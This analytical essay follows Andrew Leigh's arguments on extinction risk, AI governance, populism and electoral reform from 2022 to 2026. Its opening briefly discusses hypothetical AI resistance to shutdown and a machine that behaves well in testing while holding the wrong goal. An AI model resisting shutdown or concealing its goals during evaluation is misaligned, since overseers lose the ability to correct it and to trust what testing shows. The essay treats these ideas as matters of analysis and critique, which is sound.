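A machine whose goal is to do what its owner wants, but which is unsure what that is, does best by leaving its off switch alone. It can have a strong goal and still allow a shutdown, so Leigh's own remedy is a counterexample to his claim that nearly any desire brings a desire to stay on.

The result depends on the machine's uncertainty and the owner's judgment. A machine that became certain the action was good would gain nothing by waiting, and one that thought its owner often made mistakes might do better to ignore that owner. Learning from behaviour is also difficult, because people do many things they regret. Leigh accepted this in the Giblin Lecture, saying that a machine that copies what people do may reproduce impulses they "would reject on reflection".

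In the lecture, Leigh offers a different remedy, which the psychologist Samuel Johnson and colleagues call "wise AI". They want systems that recognise the limits of their knowledge, consider other perspectives and pay attention to context. Humility remains from the 2022 list, but "wise AI" describes good behaviour without the mechanism that makes Russell's proposal interesting. A machine could show all these qualities during testing and still have the wrong goal.

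### Races and international panels

Leigh warned Carroll that good designs might not be used if companies or superpowers were racing each other, because the winner might be whoever had taken the least care. He wanted rival teams to coordinate and governments to agree on guidelines for ethical AI. He thought this would cost far less than Elon Musk's plan to protect humanity by settling other planets. He also thought Musk's plan would not prevent the loss of everything we have built on Earth.

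His example was a 2018 proposal by Justin Trudeau and Emmanuel Macron, then the leaders of Canada and France, for an international panel on AI. They modelled it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. Leigh said the Trump administration did not support it, partly because it thought the panel would impede AI development. He replied that it would impede only "bad artificial intelligence", and that we should "get the guard rails in place before we build the highway".

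This is accurate for 2018 and 2019 but omits that the proposal became the Global Partnership on AI, which the same Trump administration joined in May 2020, well before Leigh's interview. The partnership started work that June, with the United States and Australia among its founding members. It concentrated on subjects such as data governance and the future of work, so it was not the body Leigh had in mind.

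The United Nations came closer in August 2025, when the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess AI. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, so Leigh's description of American reluctance fits the second Trump administration better than the end of the first. Even with American support, a panel could only establish what is known about the risks. The climate panel has done that since 1988, yet Leigh told Carroll that the climate pledges from the Glasgow summit were inadequate.

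He was also too quick to say that guardrails would slow only bad AI. Developers often can't tell in advance which systems are dangerous, so a rule that makes them stop and check will delay useful systems too. Leigh conceded this in the Giblin Lecture, where he said that closer scrutiny of the most advanced AI could be worthwhile even if it modestly delayed progress.

### What he kept and dropped by 2026

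The 2061 forecast is already out of date. When Grace and her colleagues asked 2,778 researchers the same question in late 2023, the median date for an even chance was 2047. The third task Leigh mentioned to Carroll was solving mathematical problems. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem", November 2026). The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day ("Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis", November 2026). One proof doesn't meet the survey's definition, which covers every task, but Carroll's doubts about the pace of progress look much weaker than they did in 2022.

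In the Giblin Lecture, Leigh kept the paperclip example, the resistance to shutdown and the worry about a race, but left out the 2061 date, the board games, Asimov and the Trudeau-Macron panel. He took the researchers' view of the danger from Grace's later survey. Respondents answered three differently worded questions about the chance of extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the median answer was 5 or 10 per cent. The median respondent saw an even chance of an "intelligence explosion", in which technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years.

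On the radio that morning he simplified this, saying in the Australian Treasury transcript that a typical AI researcher puts the chance that superintelligence "ends the world" at around 5 per cent, and that he wouldn't board a plane with a 5 per cent chance of crashing. The survey's questions did not assume that anyone had built a superintelligence, and they included outcomes that people would survive. The plane comparison is also incomplete. People accept a 5 per cent risk of death from an operation if they need it badly enough, though they make that decision for themselves, whereas an AI company takes the risk for everyone.

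When Leigh spoke to Carroll about AI in 2022, he talked almost entirely about machines with the wrong values. The largest addition in his lecture is the danger from people who control AI. He said that a government or company with a superintelligence that obeyed it perfectly could gain such an advantage that elections, competition and diplomacy would no longer restrain it. Preventing machines from having the wrong values would not reduce this danger, and might increase it.

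He also suggested limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to design their successors. This fits poorly with his record in government. In *Fears rogue AI could lead to ultimate demise of humans*, a news agency report on the lecture, Zac de Silva noted that the government had planned mandatory guardrails for AI but then decided to rely on existing laws, and that Leigh was among the senior Labor figures who favoured light regulation.

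Leigh defended that approach a month later in a speech that the Australian Treasury published as *Competition policy for invisible agents* (2026). It concerns AI agents that shop, set prices and negotiate for people. An agent might steer its user towards sellers who pay a commission, and sellers' agents might learn to keep prices high without anyone telling them to collude. Leigh argued that consumer law already covers much of this, and he warned that complex safety rules can protect large companies from smaller rivals. His position is reasonable for shopping agents, but consumer law offers much less protection against a laboratory in another country whose AI is designing a more powerful successor.

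Most of his other speeches and interviews on AI in 2026 were about work and business. In his New Daily article *In the age of AI, judgment may be Australia's scarcest resource* (2026), adapted from a lecture in March, he argued that AI makes routine knowledge cheaper and makes judgment and accountability more valuable, but he did not mention extinction.

Leigh spent one sentence on existential risk from AI in *What Should AI Love?* (2026), a speech he gave at the National Press Club in October, and he attributed the warning to "some of the architects" of the most advanced models. Most of the speech is about AI companions and the values that companies build into their systems. In 2022 he had wanted to avoid locking in a moral code. In the speech, he said it was essential to embed the right values, and that a machine asked to help us live can't have a value-free goal. He wanted AI to increase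 people's control over their lives and strengthen their relationships.

He also predicted that the AI systems of 2030 would be a hundred times as capable as today's if the current pace continued. He had earlier cited a measure of the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, based on how long the tasks take a person. That length doubles about every seven months, so it would grow a hundredfold in just under four years. But an AI that can complete tasks a hundred times as long is not necessarily a hundred times as capable.

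*Transcript* (2026), on Leigh's website, records his November interview with Steve Austin, who had also interviewed him about the book in 2021. Austin asked whether Australia should develop its own AI models. Leigh said that the most advanced models were largely confined to the United States and China, and that Australia would do better with applications such as reading medical scans. If he is right, mostly other governments would have to impose the limits on self-improvement that he proposed in May.

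## Why he thought populism raises the risk, and what he proposed

Leigh took most of what he said about the separate dangers from other writers, such as Ord and Russell. He added the link with populism, which he told Carroll was his "particular lens on catastrophic risk". In his Australian Book Review article, Evans considered this link the book's original contribution.

Leigh argues in the book that dealing with a long-term threat takes strong science, effective institutions, global engagement, and a sense of cooperation and order. He says populists oppose all four. He told The Canberra Times that populism "fires people up, trashes institutions and undermines global collaboration".

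### Bar fights and broken agreements

According to Global Geneva, Leigh told Limorenko that populist politics can feel like a constant bar fight, and that someone in a bar fight is unlikely to be thinking about their retirement fund. The comparison also applies to populists' opponents, who have to fight back. It plausibly explains where politicians' attention goes, but Leigh offered no measure of the effect, and politicians also neglected extinction risk in calmer times.

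Leigh said that populists attack experts because they are looking for elites to demonise, and that climate scientists have often been the target. His Australian examples were about COVID-19. He accused Craig Kelly, an MP who had left the governing Liberal Party for the United Australia Party, of spreading misinformation about the disease, and One Nation, Pauline Hanson's anti-immigration party, of undermining health policy. Neither party was in government, and by then nearly nine in ten Australians aged 16 and over had received two vaccine doses, so the national damage was probably small.

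The evidence is better on institutions. The sociologists Cole and Schofer (2022) found that populist governments of every kind, left and right, are associated with rapid and severe erosion of liberal democracy. They also found that left-wing populists carry out their programmes effectively and reduce income inequality. Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2022), in *Populist Leaders and the Economy*, studied 51 populist presidents and prime ministers since 1900. They estimated that after 15 years a country's GDP per head was about 10 per cent lower than it would have been without a populist leader.

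Leigh also thinks populism can lead to authoritarian rule, which he added to Ord's list. A populist who destroys one country's democracy does great harm there. But authoritarian rule would be a catastrophe for all humanity only if it covered the world and lasted, and nationalists who distrust international bodies seem unlikely to build a world government.

In his Lowy Institute essay, Leigh's examples of populism harming international cooperation were Donald Trump's withdrawals from the Iran nuclear deal and the Paris climate accord. Both withdrawals did damage. The Iran deal had limited the country to enriching uranium to 3.67 per cent, but by 2021, three years after Trump left it, Iran was enriching to 60 per cent. However, Ord put the existential risk from nuclear war and from climate change at only one in 1,000 each, so doubling both would have added only about 0.2 percentage points to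 his total. Populism could substantially raise that total only through engineered pandemics and AI.

### How many populists, and how they handled COVID-19

Leigh wrote in the same essay that the number of populist leaders in office had quintupled since 1990. This matches a count by the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, which found four populists in power in 1990 and 20 in 2018. Cole and Schofer cite a different estimate that shows a nearly fivefold increase, from three in 1990 to 14 in 2017.

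The number of populist leaders then fell while Leigh was writing and promoting the book. The Independent reported that the Tony Blair Institute had counted 19 at the start of 2020 but that its next paper put the number at a 20-year low. In a later update, the institute counted 12, one more than at the beginning of 2023. Funke and his colleagues wrote in 2022 that populism was at an all-time high, with more than a quarter of nations under populist government, but their list of leaders stops in 2020.

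Counting populist leaders gives the president of the United States the same weight as the prime minister of a small country, so it understates the importance of Trump's return in 2025. The fall in their number is still awkward for Leigh's argument, and populism can't be the only cause of democratic decline. The institute noted that concern about the decline was near its peak even with few populists in office, and that more than 70 per cent of the world's people lived under autocracy.

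Leigh also wrote that populists had made the pandemic much worse. Michael Bayerlein and colleagues compared 42 countries in *Populism and COVID-19* (2021) and found that excess deaths in 2020, relative to the normal number of deaths, were about twice as high under populist governments. They attributed this to weaker restrictions and to messages that encouraged people to take less care. The result supports Leigh, though the comparison includes few populist governments, and those countries differed from the others in many ways.

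Brett Meyer, who worked on the Tony Blair Institute's counts, reviewed populists' responses early in the pandemic and found that most had taken the virus seriously. Trump and Jair Bolsonaro of Brazil were in the minority that played it down. But Trump's government spent more than $10 billion on Operation Warp Speed, which paid for vaccines before anyone knew whether they would work. Leigh told Limorenko that vaccine development had gone "remarkably well all things considered", but he did not mention that Trump's government had funded much of it.

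### Asteroids and the climate

Carroll thought opposing the end of humanity should be the easiest thing for two parties to agree on. Leigh replied that the parties had agreed about asteroids. When the films *Armageddon* and *Deep Impact* came out in 1998, he said, NASA set up its Planetary Defense Coordination Office, and spending on tracking asteroids rose. Senator Ted Cruz asked at a hearing what it would take to avoid having to send Bruce Willis into space. But people within both the United States and Australia remained deeply divided on climate change.

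Leigh's dates are wrong, since NASA set up the Planetary Defense Coordination Office in 2016. He was probably thinking of a smaller office it opened in 1998 to track objects near the Earth. But Congress had already asked for a study of the problem in 1990, and in 1994 people watched a comet hit Jupiter. Cruz made his joke in 2013, a month after a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than a thousand people. Real impacts probably did at least as much as the films to prompt action. Leigh himself called the asteroid films an exception, because Hollywood has made plenty of films about pandemics, nuclear war and AI without getting people "off the couch".

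He is right that asteroid defence had support from both parties, including from a populist president. The first Trump administration requested $150 million for planetary defence in its 2019 budget. Part of this was for DART, the spacecraft that NASA crashed into a small asteroid in September 2022, shortening the asteroid's orbit by about half an hour.

Leigh suggested that an asteroid is the closest thing to the alien invasion that Ronald Reagan thought would unite Americans and Russians. Money is a simpler explanation for why asteroid defence meets less resistance than cutting emissions. DART, NASA's test of asteroid deflection, cost about $330 million, and no industry loses anything when NASA deflects an asteroid. Cutting emissions means replacing most of the world's energy supply, and Leigh told Carroll that people who profit from the present system had exploited the uncertainties in climate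 models. Their resistance is older than the recent rise of populism. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries from commitments, and in 2001 George W. Bush, who was not a populist, abandoned the Kyoto Protocol.

### A forecast about AI

In the Lowy Institute essay, Leigh predicted that an international agreement on AI safety would probably be impossible "if the populists run the show". Trump's statements in the autumn of 2026 are mixed evidence for this prediction. He said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in "Trump says AI risks can be managed..." (November 2026). Later that month he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's "Trump warns against robust regulations..."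 (November 2026).

This supports Leigh's forecast more than it contradicts it, since an agreement that opposes robust regulation would do little to restrain anyone. But populism may not be the main obstacle. When the United States refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Britain's Labour government refused as well. Trump's condition about China also reflects a rivalry that a president with no populist leanings would face. Leigh had described the logic of such a race to Carroll without mentioning populism.

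### Changing how people vote

Leigh told Carroll that America had stopped updating its democracy. He wanted elections on weekends or holidays, reform of the electoral college (the system under which states choose the president) and, as his most radical proposal, compulsory voting. He said Americans already have to serve on juries and fill in the census, so voting could be a civic duty too. In Australia, the fine for not voting is less than an hour's average wage. He thought the fine worked by making people feel they ought to vote, not by frightening them. In the book he also recommends independent bodies to draw electoral boundaries, and ranked-choice voting, where voters number the candidates in order of preference.

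Carroll saw no chance of the United States adopting compulsory voting, because if one party backed it the other would oppose it. Leigh answered that it would take leaders willing to put the country ahead of their party, and that both parties had produced such leaders before. But he conceded that reform would be hard while almost three-quarters of Republican voters believed Trump had won the 2020 election.

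The reviewers doubted the reforms would be enough even if they passed. The political scientist Paul ’t Hart (2021), in *Welcome to the Titanic*, praised Leigh's account of the dangers but called the proposals "institutional tinkering for Americans". He compared them with the end of Al Gore's *An Inconvenient Truth*, which follows 200 pages of climate catastrophe with advice about light bulbs and warm sweaters. He cited the Israeli scholar Yehezkel Dror's plan for a global directorate of trained technocrats, with the military power to enforce its decisions, as an example of a remedy on the right scale. But that plan would come very close to the worldwide authoritarian rule that Leigh fears.

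Evans pointed out that Australia has had weekend polling, compulsory voting, independent boundaries and ranked voting for decades. He accepted that they may have spared the country some of populism's worst excesses, but he saw no sign that they had produced far-sighted government. Later events have strengthened his objection. One Nation won a lower house seat at an election for the first time in May 2026, at the Farrer by-election (QOSHE, *This fury is generational*, 2026). ANU Reporter described Hanson as the country's "most potent electoral force in 2026".

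Brazil is another hard case for Leigh because it elected Bolsonaro in 2018 despite having compulsory voting, Sunday elections and a popular vote for president. Replacing the electoral college with a popular vote would have kept Trump out in 2016, when he received almost three million fewer votes than Hillary Clinton, but not in 2024, when he received more votes than his opponent.

Christopher Coyne, an economist at George Mason University, argued in his review for the Independent Institute that citizens may still want populists even under better rules. If experts then overrule them, the result is the kind of government Leigh is trying to prevent. Coyne also objected that Leigh relies on governments to remove dangers that governments create. Only states have built nuclear weapons, and Coyne credits the disarmament movement, with its millions of ordinary members, for much of the pressure not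 to use them. Leigh marched in that movement as a teenager, so he could accept this without conceding much. But the decision to take missiles off hair-trigger alert still rests with governments.

Leigh answered the reviewers best when he discussed the causes of populism. He told Carroll that the loss of good manufacturing jobs had fed populist anger, and in the Lowy Institute essay he called for well-paid jobs in places hit by technological change and for education open to everyone. The economist David Autor and colleagues found that American areas with more competition from Chinese imports moved further towards the Republicans in 2016, which supports the economic part of his explanation. But Leigh gave no detail about how to create the jobs, and better jobs would do little about most of the other causes he gives in the book, which are racial fear, rapid cultural change, complacent party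 elites and luck in close elections.

Leigh also had a smaller suggestion for individuals, drawn from *Politics Is for Power* by the political scientist Eitan Hersh. Hersh argues that Americans treat politics like a sport, cheering and jeering from the stands. Leigh thought they should work on local problems instead, where party labels matter less and people have to deal with each other. This might make politics less bitter, but local groups have little influence over nuclear weapons or AI.

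### Getting ahead of a hoax

Carroll asked how governments could better persuade people to get vaccinated. Leigh wanted them to warn people about false stories before they spread, because a hoax is hard to dislodge once people believe it. His example was a rumour in Indigenous Australian communities that the government was offering them the COVID-19 vaccine first to test it on them. He said the rumour had reached these communities before the government did, and vaccination rates there were poor. Slow delivery of vaccines to many of these communities was also to blame.

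Leigh recommended that officials who have to mention a lie use a "fact sandwich", in which they state the truth, mention the lie, then state the truth again. He said the technique came out of randomised trials and that repeating a hoax can fix it more firmly in people's minds.

Research gives this advice only partial support. Nadia Brashier and colleagues (2021) showed people true and false headlines, with labels saying which were which before, during or after reading. A week later, the labels shown afterwards had reduced mistakes by about 25 per cent, and those shown beforehand by only 6 per cent. Warnings about the tricks that misinformation relies on, such as scapegoating, have worked better than warnings about single headlines, though the gains are modest. Briony Swire-Thompson and colleagues (2021) found that the order of the parts of a correction made little difference. Most later studies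 have also not found that repeating a myth to correct it makes people believe it more. Leigh told Carroll that intuition is a poor guide here and that governments should test their messages, which has held up better than his advice about the sandwich.

### Stoicism without a strategy

The book ends with Stoicism, the ancient philosophy of self-control, and its four virtues of courage, prudence, justice and moderation. Leigh told Carroll that you can't fight angry populism with more anger, and that the answer is a calm and disciplined politics. He gave Marcus Aurelius, Epictetus, Gandhi and Nelson Mandela as models.

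When Carroll asked how to make people wiser and more Stoic, Leigh admitted he had no good strategy for spreading the philosophy and suggested that Ryan Holiday, who writes popular books about it, might have one. Carroll objected that everyone agrees with a list of virtues until someone puts them into practice and they turn out to mean, for example, letting in immigrants. Leigh replied that for a politician, Stoicism meant resisting the urge "to go for the jugular" and avoiding needless personal attacks, and that people should treat televised shouting matches as a source of amusement. He did not say how to settle disagreements over what the virtues require. Carroll concluded that the best anyone can do may be to set an example, and Leigh agreed.

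Setting an example is hard in an election fight. In the Australian Treasury's *Interview with Trudy McIntosh, Afternoon Agenda, Sky News* (June 2026), Leigh said that One Nation's leaders "confect outrage" and take their methods from right-wing populists abroad. When McIntosh asked whether he risked insulting the party's voters, he said he meant only its leaders. The Stoics he cites would approve of that restraint. But he also said that One Nation takes money from billionaires and that Labor supports "battlers, rather than billionaires", which is a mild version of the contrast between the people and an elite that he objects to in populists.

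### From populism to anger

As a minister, Leigh has often discussed populism, but mostly separately from extinction. *The politics of abundance and the perils of 'zero-sum' thinking* (Leigh, 2025), a lecture he gave at the ANU that September, linked populism to the belief that one person's gain must be another's loss. He cited a survey of about 2,000 voters after the 2022 Australian election, in which 54 per cent said that a few big interests run the government for themselves, 45 per cent that immigrants take jobs from people born in Australia, and 23 per cent that women seek power by controlling men.

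People who agreed with one of these statements were more likely to agree with the others, and supporters of One Nation and the United Australia Party agreed most. Leigh acknowledged that the questions may detect right-wing versions of the belief more easily than left-wing ones. The first question is also a doubtful measure, since a person can think big interests run the government without thinking that every gain has a loser. Leigh did not connect the belief to his argument about extinction, though it would have fit, since someone who expects every agreement to have a loser will distrust a treaty that protects everyone.

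The Australian Treasury's text of Leigh's Giblin Lecture of May 2026 doesn't mention populism. In the lecture, Leigh explained the neglect of extinction risk by incentives that affect every government. One of them is that prevention brings little political reward. A government that tightens access to dangerous pathogens succeeds if nothing happens, and it can't easily show voters a disaster that never took place. This explains more than populism does, because governments of every kind have left the Biological Weapons Convention with a tiny budget for decades, including when few populists were in power.

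In *The Anger Machine*, a lecture in Melbourne in October 2026, Leigh (2026) said that the federal police receive about a thousand reports a year of threats against federal politicians. He blamed political anger mainly on social media. Inflation, inequality and housing matter, he argued, but they vary too much between countries to explain a change happening in so many at once. He described how platforms moved from showing friends' posts in chronological order to showing posts, often from strangers, that an algorithm expects people to react to.

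That may help to explain why politics has become angrier, but it does not explain the rise of populism that he described in 2021. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *High Tide?* (2020), the number of populist governments rose rapidly between the mid-2000s and the early 2010s. TikTok, whose success pushed its rivals towards feeds full of strangers, did not launch until 2017.

Leigh also became more tolerant of anger. Following the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, he distinguished anger aimed at righting a wrong from anger aimed at making someone suffer, and he called the first kind noble. The ancient Stoics would have disagreed. Seneca, who wrote a treatise on anger, thought a good person can correct an injustice without being angry.

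Leigh now has a more practical answer to Carroll's question about how to calm people down. In the Melbourne lecture he called for safer platforms and more occasions for people to meet as neighbours. He had earlier told McIntosh that Australia's minimum age for social media, which keeps children under 16 from holding accounts on the main platforms, was part of rebuilding trust. Those children can't vote until they are 18, so it will be some years before the law could affect an election.
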